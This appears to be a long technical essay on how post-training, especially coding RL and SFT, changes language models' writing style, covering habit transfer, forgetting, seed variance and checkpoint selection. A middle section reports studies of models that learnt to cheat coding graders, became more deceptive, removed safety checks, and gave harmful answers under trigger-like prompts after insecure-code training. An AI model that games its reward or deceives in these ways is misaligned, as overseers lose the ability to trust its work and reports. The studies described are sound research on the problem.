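The model still distinguished between the two settings. Suppose it mentioned goblins once in 10,000 ordinary responses and 78 times in 10,000 Nerdy ones. If both rates doubled, there would be one more mention per 10,000 ordinary responses and 78 more per 10,000 Nerdy ones. A habit can therefore increase by the same proportion in both settings and still be hard to notice outside the one where it began. It becomes noticeable when the company serves a huge number of ordinary responses, or when the habit was already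 fairly common in them.

An important gap in the audit is that OpenAI does not report training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, so something else in the run could have made the model mention goblins more often in both settings. The same-task comparison makes this less likely, because it identified a reward that favoured the words, and OpenAI applied that reward in only one setting. Transfer is the most natural explanation for the rise in the other setting.

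### How a habit reaches the next model

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding Nerdy responses. OpenAI's staff noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex.

OpenAI attributes the spread to developers reusing rollouts, the answers a model writes during RL. Some of these answers contain the habit, and developers later use some of them as SFT examples for the next model. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found similar habits with "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

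A habit can become more common when developers train a new model on the higher-scoring answers of an earlier one. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and that the developers keep the better-scoring half of all answers as examples. If 80% of the goblin answers are kept, 3.2% of the examples will mention one. If the new model matches its examples, repeating the same selection on its answers would raise the rate to about 5.1%. This could happen without the developers ever rewarding the word itself, as long as it remained more common among answers that scored well.

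It is hard to say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came through the data. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected that model directly. OpenAI later removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. Because it did both, a fall in creature words in later models wouldn't show which change had mattered more.

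A controlled experiment on a smaller model gives clearer evidence that SFT data can carry a verbal habit. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) noticed that the open model Tülu 3 often ended answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 of its SFT examples contained this pattern. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of the original examples and copies with the phrase removed. Models trained only on examples without the phrase never used it, so the habit had not come from pretraining. When some examples contained the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the mixture.

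RL did not reliably remove such habits afterwards. Murray and colleagues followed three others through the published training stages of Tülu 3. One was a tendency to omit introductions such as "Sure, here is the code" when a prompt contained the words "Write a Python function". Preference tuning and RL sometimes strengthened the habits and sometimes weakened them, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

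The same loop could occur in coding if a team saves rollouts in which the code passed its tests and uses them to teach the next model how to work as an agent. If the team selects only by test results, it keeps a closing message such as "B2 stays red until the backfill lands" along with the correct patch. This changes prose more directly than a reward for passing tests does, because SFT trains the model to copy the message itself. The new model doesn't need to share any parameters with the old one, so a habit could also pass between companies when developers use examples from another company's model, as the Tülu team did.

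### Habits tied to features of the prompt

Some habits spread less evenly than the goblins did. Tülu 3's closing phrase depended on the two-part format of the question. Murray and colleagues also found that the model sometimes wrote code nobody had asked for when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses were in one coding dataset. The model had apparently learnt to treat formal language as a sign that the user wanted code.

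Commercial models make similar mistakes. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 a short list of sentences such as "If it's sunny, go for a walk", it turned the list into Python. This example shows that coding habits can appear in a conversation unrelated to software if the prompt looks enough like code. The researchers found it with a program that searches for prompts that produce misplaced behaviour, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users meet the problem.

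Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of dependence for harmful behaviour in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% flawed code gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time.

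If prose style behaves the same way, developers who test it with everyday questions could miss most of the problem. The model might write a good letter in a plain chat window and a dense one inside a coding tool. This could help explain why programmers complained about Claude even though Arena's votes were tied, although long coding sessions would produce much the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask for the same letter at the start of a session, once in a plain chat and once with the coding tool's system prompt.

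### When models learn to cheat on coding tasks

Some of the best evidence that coding RL can affect unrelated behaviour comes from studies of reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task properly. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family that OpenAI had trained on the same kinds of programming tasks. By the end of training, the copy whose grader missed a form of cheating tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while the copy with a stricter grader almost never tried.

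This experiment is close to ideal for the question of prose, since the two copies started from the same point, trained on the same kind of tasks, and differed in what the grader rewarded. Neither copy gave malicious answers on the researchers' main test, but on narrower tests the copy that had learnt to cheat was more deceptive. It more often gave confident answers to questions that needed tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its objective. Its answers about events after its training data ended were not clearly worse than the other copy's.

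The first of these habits became more common during RL in the copy that cheated and less common in the copy with the strict grader. So practice on code made the model more or less honest depending on what the reward favoured.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that models that learnt to cheat during the kind of RL training the company uses also misbehaved in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic team substantially reduced this spread with inoculation prompting. Developers using this method tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable, then leave that statement out when people use the model.

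Training rewards the same behaviour under both framings, but the new framing changes what that behaviour implies about the model. Cheating against the user's wishes is what an untrustworthy assistant would do, so rewarding it may strengthen that general trait. If the model has permission to exploit the task, it is following instructions, and the training is less likely to change how it behaves elsewhere.

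Dubiński and colleagues tested the method on a harmless imitation of the problem. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that told it to do so. When the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, as they would in RL, the trained model gave harmful answers to other questions 11.6% of the time under the same prompt. The rate was 21.6% when the training answers came from a different model. The version trained on its own output gave no harmful answers under a similar instruction or one with the opposite meaning. Framing therefore confined much of the habit to one context but did not remove it. The experiment used small-scale SFT, so the rates may be quite different in commercial RL.

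None of these studies measured prose, but they suggest that a habit spreads further when the training prompts give no reason for it that is specific to the task. A model trained on coding tasks that don't specify a reader might learn to be terse with everyone. If the prompts specified that the reader was another agent with access to the whole session, terse notes would suit that reader, and the model might be less inclined to write that way to people.

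### Whether coding rewards resemble the goblin reward

OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to judge whether an answer had a certain personality, so it scored style directly. Unit tests don't measure style, so mentioning a goblin or writing a clear sentence doesn't affect the score. The audit is therefore good evidence that a style can spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded, but it doesn't show that rewarding models for passing tests produces a bad style in the first place.

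The studies of cheating have the same limit. Cheating raised the reward, so RL consistently strengthened it. A reward based only on tests doesn't consistently strengthen terse prose unless terseness helps the model pass. If it doesn't help, a style the model picked up by accident while coding could still spread to its emails, but that style could just as easily be clear.

Kernion's account of Claude is closer to the goblin case, because rewarding text that suits other models favours a way of writing, much as the Nerdy reward did. Length penalties and model graders can do the same. The audit makes it more plausible that habits learnt from any of these would spread to ordinary conversations.

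A dense style may spread differently from a single word, though. "Goblin" seldom belongs in an email, so it is easy to spot there and trace to training. Density is harder to spot and trace because it involves many small choices, such as whether to define a term, and the best choice depends on the reader. Ordinary preference training might also limit the spread of a dense style, because it gives a model much more practice in explaining things to people than in avoiding the word "goblin".

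OpenAI's method could test this. A company could take rollouts from the same coding task, sort them into dense and plain ones, and check which of its rewards scored the dense ones higher. It could also track how densely the model wrote emails during training. If no reward favoured dense rollouts, the company would have to look for another cause, perhaps in its SFT data. If one did, and the emails also became denser, the company could repeat the training without that reward to see whether it was the cause.

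## What reinforcement learning preserves and what it loses

Reinforcement learning on code could also harm a model's prose through what researchers call forgetting, even if it teaches the model no bad habits. When a neural network learns a new task, it can lose abilities that the task doesn't exercise, so a model could get worse at writing as it gets better at coding.

Most experiments suggest that RL causes little forgetting. But few measured prose, and a model can change how it normally writes while keeping the ability to write differently.

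### The alignment tax

The idea that post-training improves one ability while weakening another goes back at least to InstructGPT, although in that case benchmark performance was what got worse. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences, and people preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the training also worsened performance on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, which OpenAI called an "alignment tax".

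OpenAI greatly reduced the losses by adding updates during RL that raised the probability of text from the pretraining data. People liked the answers about as much as before. Learning from preferences therefore didn't have to cause such large losses. They seem to have arisen largely because the RL stage gave the model no practice in its other abilities.

The same remedy might help a coding model's prose less. Training on web text keeps a model good at continuing web text, but few web pages explain a finished bug fix to the person who asked for it.

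### Forgetting after RL and after SFT

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets under RL and under SFT. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. Some copies learnt from example answers (SFT), and others learnt by GRPO, an RL method, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

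A copy that has learnt little has usually forgotten little too, so to compare the methods fairly, the researchers trained dozens of copies with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. Scores on the old benchmarks hardly moved as RL improved the new skill, whereas they fell sharply with SFT even when mathematics improved only slightly. When the new skill was chemistry or tool use, SFT did most of its damage as the model approached high accuracy.

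Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The researchers studied this most closely in a tiny network that had to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (odd or even). They measured forgetting by testing how well the network still recognised pictures of clothes. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. The size of the parameter change accounted for only 34% to 58% in the tiny network, which is another reason not to judge an update by counting changed parameters.

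In RL, unlike in SFT, the model learns from its own answers and from failures. To find out which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a form of RL that ignored failures, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used both good and bad answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. So the benefit came from using the model's own answers. SFT can have the same benefit if the examples are close enough to what the model would have written. In the tiny network, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than RL.

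### Why learning from one's own answers keeps a model close

Let p be the original model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and P its chance of passing the tests. Let p_pass be the same distribution with the failures removed. For any new distribution q that contains only passing answers,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_pass) + log(1/P)

The last term is the same for every q, and the other is zero only when q equals p_pass. So the perfect policy closest to the original keeps all the passing answers in their original proportions, as the best policy under a KL penalty does.

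Suppose the model passes half the time, and 90% of its passing answers are in plain prose and the rest are terse. Removing the failures leaves 90% of the answers in plain prose, with a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model. SFT on terse examples could also bring the pass rate to 100%, but all the answers would then be terse and the divergence would be 3.0.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a pass/fail reward converges to the policy closest to the original model among those that always pass, even without a KL penalty. It does this by reweighting answers the model already gives.

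This result is reassuring about coding rewards, but it applies only to rewards that treat all passing answers alike. A length penalty gives the shortest passing answers the highest reward, and the policy closest to the original model that gives only those answers is terse. In practice, chance can also change how often a model uses each style, as happened when Clark, Martin and Mahowald trained a small model without a length penalty or a KL penalty. The model could still write correct sentences, but it lost its original mixture of styles.

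### Whether mathematics training transfers

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained three copies on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two learnt by SFT from a stronger model's correct solutions, one from solutions with long reasoning and the other from solutions without it. The third learnt by RL with a reward for correct answers.

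| Score (%) | Mathematics, average of 4 tests | Coding | Instruction following | Average of 4 non-reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 29.7 | 69.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT with long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.9 | 42.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT without it | 32.3 | 23.5 | 41.4 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 40.6 | 70.0 | 53.2 |

The four non-reasoning tests cover instruction following, conversation, common sense about time and spotting false statements. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics the most and didn't lower any of these four scores, while supervised fine-tuning more than halved their average in one case. A comparison of more than 20 published models showed the same pattern, though those models also differed in many other ways.

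Some of the losses under SFT may come from changes in answer format rather than forgetting. After SFT with long reasoning, the model scored 1.7% on the conversation test and 2.3% on false statements. Scores that low suggest that it often stopped answering in a form the scoring program could read. Some of RL's gains may also come from format, because a base model has not yet learnt to answer questions and can improve a lot just by answering in the expected way.

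One of the study's examples is a writing task, an email resigning from a job. Huan and colleagues checked whether the base model would have ranked each token in the trained models' text differently. They found 14 tokens that had changed rank in the RL model's text, compared with 158 in the SFT model's. The 158 included many uses of "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", though many of these words probably came from reasoning before the email rather than the email itself. Still, in this one example, RL on mathematics left the model's writing close to what the base model would have produced.

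### Training on one domain after another

Coding RL is usually one of several stages in training a commercial model, so a later stage might undo what an earlier one taught. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters one domain at a time. After SFT, the models went through RL on human preferences, then on following instructions, then on mathematics, and finally on two kinds of coding, competitive programming followed by repairs to real software. NVIDIA used no KL penalty.

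The 8-billion-parameter model still finished RL with much higher scores than it started with. Its score rose from 70.0 to 87.9 on ArenaHard, an AI-judged benchmark, and from 70.8 to 90.2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple instructions about the form of an answer. Its score for repairing software rose from 26.1 to 37.2. The larger model also improved on all three.

Two stages of coding training did not erase what the model had learnt about pleasing users and following instructions. But the final scores would be the same if preference training had raised ArenaHard to 92 and coding training had then lowered it by a few points. NVIDIA says, though, that later stages rarely lowered the scores gained in earlier ones.

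NVIDIA gives several reasons for this. The model keeps producing its old behaviour during RL, and that behaviour tends to persist while it still earns a good reward. The rewards in different domains also mostly agree, since a less rambling answer is better almost everywhere. But NVIDIA expects forgetting when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one, especially on similar prompts. Its example is a reward for concise answers that follows one for detailed, step-by-step reasoning. A length penalty, or practice in writing for other models, might have a similar effect on an assistant that had learnt to explain things fully.

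NVIDIA chose the order of the stages partly because preference training could also hurt performance in mathematics. In early experiments, leaving mathematics prompts in the preference stage lowered the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by 2%. This small alignment tax came from using an unreliable reward on those prompts. NVIDIA avoided it by removing them, along with prompts on competitive programming.

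### What happened to instruction following

A user who dislikes a dense answer can ask for a plainer one, but this helps only if the model follows the instruction. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) found that training on mathematics can make a model comply less often. Its 420 mathematics prompts each included one to three instructions about the form of the answer, such as using no commas, writing only in lower case or ending with a certain phrase. A program checked whether models complied. The best of 23 reasoning models followed all the instructions in only 50.7% of the prompts.

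To see what training contributed, the researchers trained four small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with SFT, RL or both. The numbers below, calculated from the published percentages, show on how many of the 420 prompts the model followed every instruction.

| Starting model | Before | After RL | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 40 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 44 | 33 | 32 |
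| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 35 | 33 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 33 | 34 | 36 |

RL lowered the score every time. Three of the falls are small enough to be chance, but the fall from 67 to 44 probably isn't. Giving that model a small extra reward for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began raised its score to 61, but the same reward did little for the two models that already specialised in mathematics.

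Long reasoning seems to be part of the problem. The researchers continued RL on another small model with a limit on the length of its answers. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model followed all the instructions on 80 prompts, up from 72, but got worse at mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it got better at mathematics but followed all the instructions on only 60 prompts.

The models may still have been able to follow the instructions. Repeating them at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised the share of responses in which Qwen3-32B followed all of them from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. Much of the failure therefore came from not applying instructions given thousands of tokens earlier. OpenAI's advice to remind GPT-6.2 who the reader is may work for a similar reason.

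Models are even worse at following instructions about their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open reasoning models on instructions about the language, format and length of their reasoning, and every model followed them less than 25% of the time. It doesn't compare models before and after RL, so they may have lacked this ability before RL.

### Chat and creative writing

A model can also keep its old abilities and still gain little in writing. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports that several reasoning models trained on mathematics did poorly on ordinary requests. One of them, SimpleRL-Zoo, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with RL, got 4.9 on WildBench, a set of real users' requests scored from −100 to 100. The standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B got 22.2.

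But on a creative-writing benchmark, SimpleRL-Zoo scored 53.2 out of 100, slightly above the instruction-tuned version (49.8) and well above the base model (36.7 or 39.1, depending on the prompt). If its developers started from the base model, RL on mathematics did not damage its creative writing and may have improved it. It didn't teach the model to handle everyday requests as well as ordinary post-training does. However, the benchmark uses a language model to grade stories, so it might not detect whether a model leaves background out of its explanations.

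Bhaskar and colleagues then trained models to reason before they answered ordinary requests, using a reward model based on human preferences. Their results include scores for the same models before and after RL:

| Starting model | Chat, before → after RL | Creative writing, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 → 35.4 | 75.1 → 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.4 → 44.0 | 78.7 → 84.3 |
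| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 → 34.7 | 69.5 → 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.1 → 39.2 | 71.0 → 75.6 |

Creative writing improved in three models but fell by 3.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B, although chat improved greatly in all four. That single fall could be noise, but even a reward meant to reflect what people like didn't guarantee better writing. RL on an equal mixture of chat and mathematics prompts improved both, so training on one need not make a model worse at the other.

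### Why the results seem to disagree

Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics left instruction following intact, while Fu and colleagues found that it could get worse. The two studies used different models and different kinds of prompts. Huan's team tested general requests, whereas Fu's team tested mathematics problems, which the model had just practiced over thousands of attempts with rewards based only on the final answer.

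Huan's measurements suggest that RL changes a model mainly on the kind of prompt it practises, while SFT changes it more broadly. After RL, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 on mathematics problems, which the model had practised, and 0.019 on the instruction-following test. The change was more than four times as large on mathematics. For SFT without long reasoning, the figures were 0.372 and 0.283, so the model changed about three-quarters as much on unrelated prompts as on mathematics.

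By the same reasoning, RL on code should change a model's writing most during coding sessions and less in other writing, such as a letter to a landlord. That fits the complaints about Claude, many of which came from programmers reading its reports on finished work. The spread of the goblins fits less well, but the Nerdy reward favoured a way of writing, while the reward in Huan's experiment depended only on correct answers.

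The difference between losing an ability and not using it also explains some of the disagreement. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model still knows something, but not how it would explain the answer, because it only has to give a single letter. Fable 5 could still write fairly normally to users after reasoning in jargon. If a model writes better when asked to, forgetting in the usual sense is a poor explanation for its worse writing.

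### Why an average can hide a change of style

Of the five studies here that compare training methods or trained models, only Bhaskar's includes a score for writing, and it gives each piece a single overall score. None of the five trained a model on code alone and scored its explanations before and after. NVIDIA's ArenaHard results come closest to such a test, but a better answer to a technical question can win on ArenaHard even if it reads worse. Bhaskar and colleagues note that the newer version of ArenaHard has a high proportion of mathematics and coding.

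Two studies from 2026 show how a single score can fail to reflect changes in prose, although both used rewards for writing rather than code. *Aligning Autoresearch* used RL to make Qwen3.5-27B write more like human experts, with a language model scoring the text against a list of criteria. Features such as sentence length, paragraphing and semicolon use moved away from human usage. When the researchers added small programs that rewarded human-like values for these features, the features moved back, but the language model's scores did not change, so those scores could not have been used to detect the drift.

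*RISE-RL* (2026) scored five qualities of creative writing separately. RL with an ordinary checklist reward lowered Qwen3-4B's scores for coherence and style. The total reward alone would not have shown which qualities had declined. A modified method improved all five.

KL divergence can also be low when a model's style has changed a lot. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are terse, and training raises that to 95% without changing anything else. The KL divergence for a whole answer is then about 1.0 or 1.5, depending on which model is the reference. In an answer of 400 tokens, that is less than 0.004 per token. If Huan's figure of 0.019 is an average per token, as such figures usually are, it is more than large enough to allow for nearly every answer becoming terse. So although a low KL divergence is good evidence that a model has kept its knowledge, it is weak evidence that its writing style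 hasn't changed.

### Whether small experiments apply to commercial training

The experiments are much smaller than commercial training. Shenfeld and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters, and say they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models. Bhaskar and colleagues used about 7,500 prompts for RL. Some changes in wording may appear only after far more training. For instance, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's use of "wait" increased mostly late in training.

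A long training run can also take a model far from where it started, even if each stage stays close to the one before. The same can happen when developers keep resetting the reference model. NVIDIA's five training stages are the best evidence that moving this far needn't harm general abilities, but the models were small and NVIDIA didn't measure the quality of their prose.

Large-scale RL may also be less protective than the versions in these experiments. NVIDIA always trained on answers from the current model. Companies that run RL across many machines often train on some answers from a slightly older copy of the model, so that processors don't sit idle. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this arrangement. The older copy writes much like the current model, so the difference may be minor.

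SFT is a more likely source of forgetting in commercial models than RL. Developers often prepare a model for coding RL by training it on another model's solutions, the kind of training that did the most damage in the experiments by Shenfeld, Huan and Fu. A company could therefore make its model's prose worse while improving its code, even if the RL did no harm. Training on the model's own successful work should be safer, since SFT on the output of an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than RL in Shenfeld's experiments. It can still pass on bad habits of style.

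## Why two training runs from the same base model can write differently

Two models post-trained from the same base model can write differently, even if both are good at code. The runs may use different examples, tasks, rewards or stages, and chance affects the results even when all of these are the same. Developers then release only one checkpoint. If a new model codes better but writes worse than the last one, something other than its coding rewards may therefore have made the writing worse.

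### What developers can vary

SFT examples are often the earliest difference between two runs. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe tests they ran to plan the conversational version of the Allen Institute's open models. They trained a model on 100,000 mixed examples, then tried adding up to 100,000 of a single kind. Adding examples based on real users' requests to chatbots raised the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by an AI, from 5.8 to 19.2, while the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, stayed at 23.2. Adding coding examples raised HumanEval to 26.8 and left AlpacaEval at 5.8.

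In a similar test of the reasoning version, chat examples raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5, but the HumanEval score fell from 35.4 to 28.7. That drop is about 11 of the benchmark's 164 problems, so some of it could be chance.

The share of coding tasks in RL matters because a model that trains more on code gets less practice on tasks where a person or a judge model scores the explanation. But the effect of a given share is hard to predict. When the Olmo team increased the proportion of coding prompts in its preference data, scores on coding benchmarks fell.

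Equal numbers of chat and coding prompts don't necessarily have equal influence. Olmo 3's version of GRPO, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the patches in a group pass, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If a judge model gives half of a group of chat answers 0.7 and the other half 0.6, their advantages are only +0.05 and −0.05, so each token in the coding group gets ten times as much weight in the update. Ordinary GRPO would give +1 and −1 in both cases. The effect of training on prose therefore depends on the algorithm and any weight the developers give the chat score, as well as on the mix of tasks.

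The order of the stages can also matter. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, preference tuning and then RL. Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, goes through SFT, RL, preference tuning and a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Preference tuning after RL can correct a habit that RL strengthened, whereas preference tuning before RL can only make the habit less likely before RL starts. But the advantage from early preference tuning can last. When Ettinger and colleagues ran RL from a preference-tuned checkpoint and from one that had only had SFT, the preference-tuned model kept its lead on AlpacaEval throughout.

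Finally, developers decide when to stop training. The Olmo team trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 RL steps, released it, and then continued training it to 2,300 steps on the same data. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. When the team repeated evaluations of the same model, AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the five-point fall is probably real.

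### How much chance can change

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. In post-training, these include the order of the examples and which answers the model samples. Chance differences early in RL can have lasting effects because the model learns from its own answers.

Researchers who repeat a training run usually compare benchmark scores rather than prose. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds, changing only the order of the data and the starting values of some added parameters. Scores varied between runs about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar, because that error bar accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

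*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve other language models, reports each agent's results on Qwen3-4B-Base from three training seeds. Most scores had a standard deviation of one to three points, but one agent's coding score had one of 6.9 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a difference of two or three points between two single runs could easily be chance.

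*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how often a model's answers agreed with the views of the US Democratic Party, which is closer to style. Across three models and five ways of post-training them, the typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Preference tuning generally made the results less dependent on the seed, and it might do the same for style if it consistently favours one way of writing.

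Chance may affect a model's use of some words more than others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models pretrained with different seeds. Their predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare words and content words. Two runs might therefore differ more in vocabulary than in basic grammar. But these models differed from the start of pretraining, so runs that share a base model should be more alike.

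None of these four studies measured how well the models wrote. The most direct evidence on wording is still the small experiment by Clark, Martin and Mahowald. Without a length or KL penalty, the seed could determine which of two wordings the model preferred. A large commercial model that is also trained on human preferences should vary much less.

### How choosing a checkpoint can make the writing worse

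Suppose a company starts four RL runs from one SFT checkpoint. It tests each finished model on code, then asks blind readers to compare its writing with that of the company's current public model, in 400 pairs of texts per checkpoint. The current model scores 68.0 on code. These numbers are invented:

| Checkpoint | Coding score | Readers who preferred its writing to the current model's |
|---|---|---|
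| SFT checkpoint | 60.0 | 40% |
| A | 71.4 | 49% |
| B | 71.9 | 56% |
| C | 72.1 | 58% |
| D | 72.4 | 46% |

Every run improved both coding and writing, and the two scores are almost uncorrelated across the four finished models (r = −0.05). But if the company chooses by coding score alone, it will release D, which has the worst writing of the four. Readers prefer the current model's writing to D's 54% of the time. Users would notice better code and worse prose, and might well blame the coding rewards.

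D leads C by only 0.3 points in coding. In the Olmo team's repeated evaluations, scores on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench had a standard deviation of about 0.29, so a second test could easily put C ahead. C's 12-point lead in writing is more than three times its standard error. If the company chose D, it would give up a real advantage in writing for a coding lead that may not exist.

This outcome needn't be rare. If coding and writing ability are unrelated among four candidates, the best coder will be the worst writer a quarter of the time. Choosing the best coder is then the same as choosing a writer at random. If writing quality is roughly normally distributed, choosing the best writer instead would improve it by about one standard deviation on average. Selecting for coding can therefore make a release's prose worse than it needed to be, even if no reward damaged it during training.

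Developers may consider more than coding scores when they choose a checkpoint. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues ran RL from two preference-tuned checkpoints. One had the best average score, and the other scored slightly lower but did better in "vibe tests", in which people judge a model's answers informally. The team ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score, then considered answer length and ran more vibe tests.

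The team tried limiting answers to about 8,000 or 16,000 tokens during RL, and the choice made little difference to benchmark scores. But when staff tested the models by using them, they noticed undesirable behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the longer limit and in the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the shorter one. The team released the other version of each model.

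### Three kinds of model from the Olmo 3 base

The Allen Institute trained a third kind of model, RL-Zero, from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base as the reasoning model Think and the conversational model Instruct. It applied RL directly to the base model, producing separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and one trained on a mixture.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from this family. For the writing test, each model wrote 16 stories per prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini compared their quality with that of the base model's stories. The variety score is higher when stories written for the same prompt differ more in meaning.

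| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model | Think after SFT | Base model |
| SFT examples | 2.3 million, with reasoning | 2.2 million, without reasoning | None |
| Preference pairs | 200,000 | 260,000 | None |
| Coding share of RL prompts | 22% | 12% | Depends on version |
| Stories preferred to the base model's | Over 97% | Over 97% | About 50% |
| Variety of stories (base model: 0.54) | About 0.20 | About 0.20 | About the same as base |

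RL alone left the quality of the stories roughly unchanged. If rewards for checkable tasks generally seriously damaged prose, the RL-Zero models should have lost most of these comparisons. However, a base model has not yet learnt to write like an assistant, so RL has less to damage than it would in a finished model. The result is also limited because the judge was a language model and because stories are a poor test of whether a model defines its terms.

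Most of the loss of variety came before RL. Averaged over 15 tasks, Think lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT, and RL restored 4 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues link the large early loss to Think's SFT answers, which came from only two models. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, but further SFT on answers from a wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. That left Instruct 38% below the base model on average, and it then lost another 23 points in preference tuning and 5 in RL.

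More variety doesn't necessarily make writing better, and a model can use varied words to tell similar stories. On the story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its stories became more alike.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model through the same kinds of stages. They had each checkpoint continue the openings of human stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, and measured how unevenly the continuations moved from topic to topic. Human writers mix small steps with sudden jumps. The base model's steps were 8% less uneven than the human ones, and the gap grew to 15% after SFT and about 22% by the end of RL. Li and colleagues say their design can't identify which data or rewards caused the change. The prompt format also changed between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, which may account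 for part of the increase from 8% to 15%.

The developers' own AlpacaEval scores give another view of what each stage did:

| Model | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | – |
| Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | – |

Preference tuning raised the chat score in all four models, and RL then lowered it in three. During RL, LiveCodeBench scores rose from 18.8 to 29.5 in the smaller Instruct model and from 49.6 to 54.7 in the larger one. On their own, these results look like a trade-off between code and chat.

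In the longer Think run, rewards for following precise instructions may have lowered the chat scores more than coding rewards did, although the run included both. AlpacaEval fell by another five points, while LiveCodeBench hardly changed (83.5 to 83.3). The largest gain was on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. That score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. In a separate experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Think checkpoint only on instructions of this kind, and AlpacaEval fell as the model got better at following them. Training on a mixture that included chat prompts scored by a judge model largely prevented the drop.

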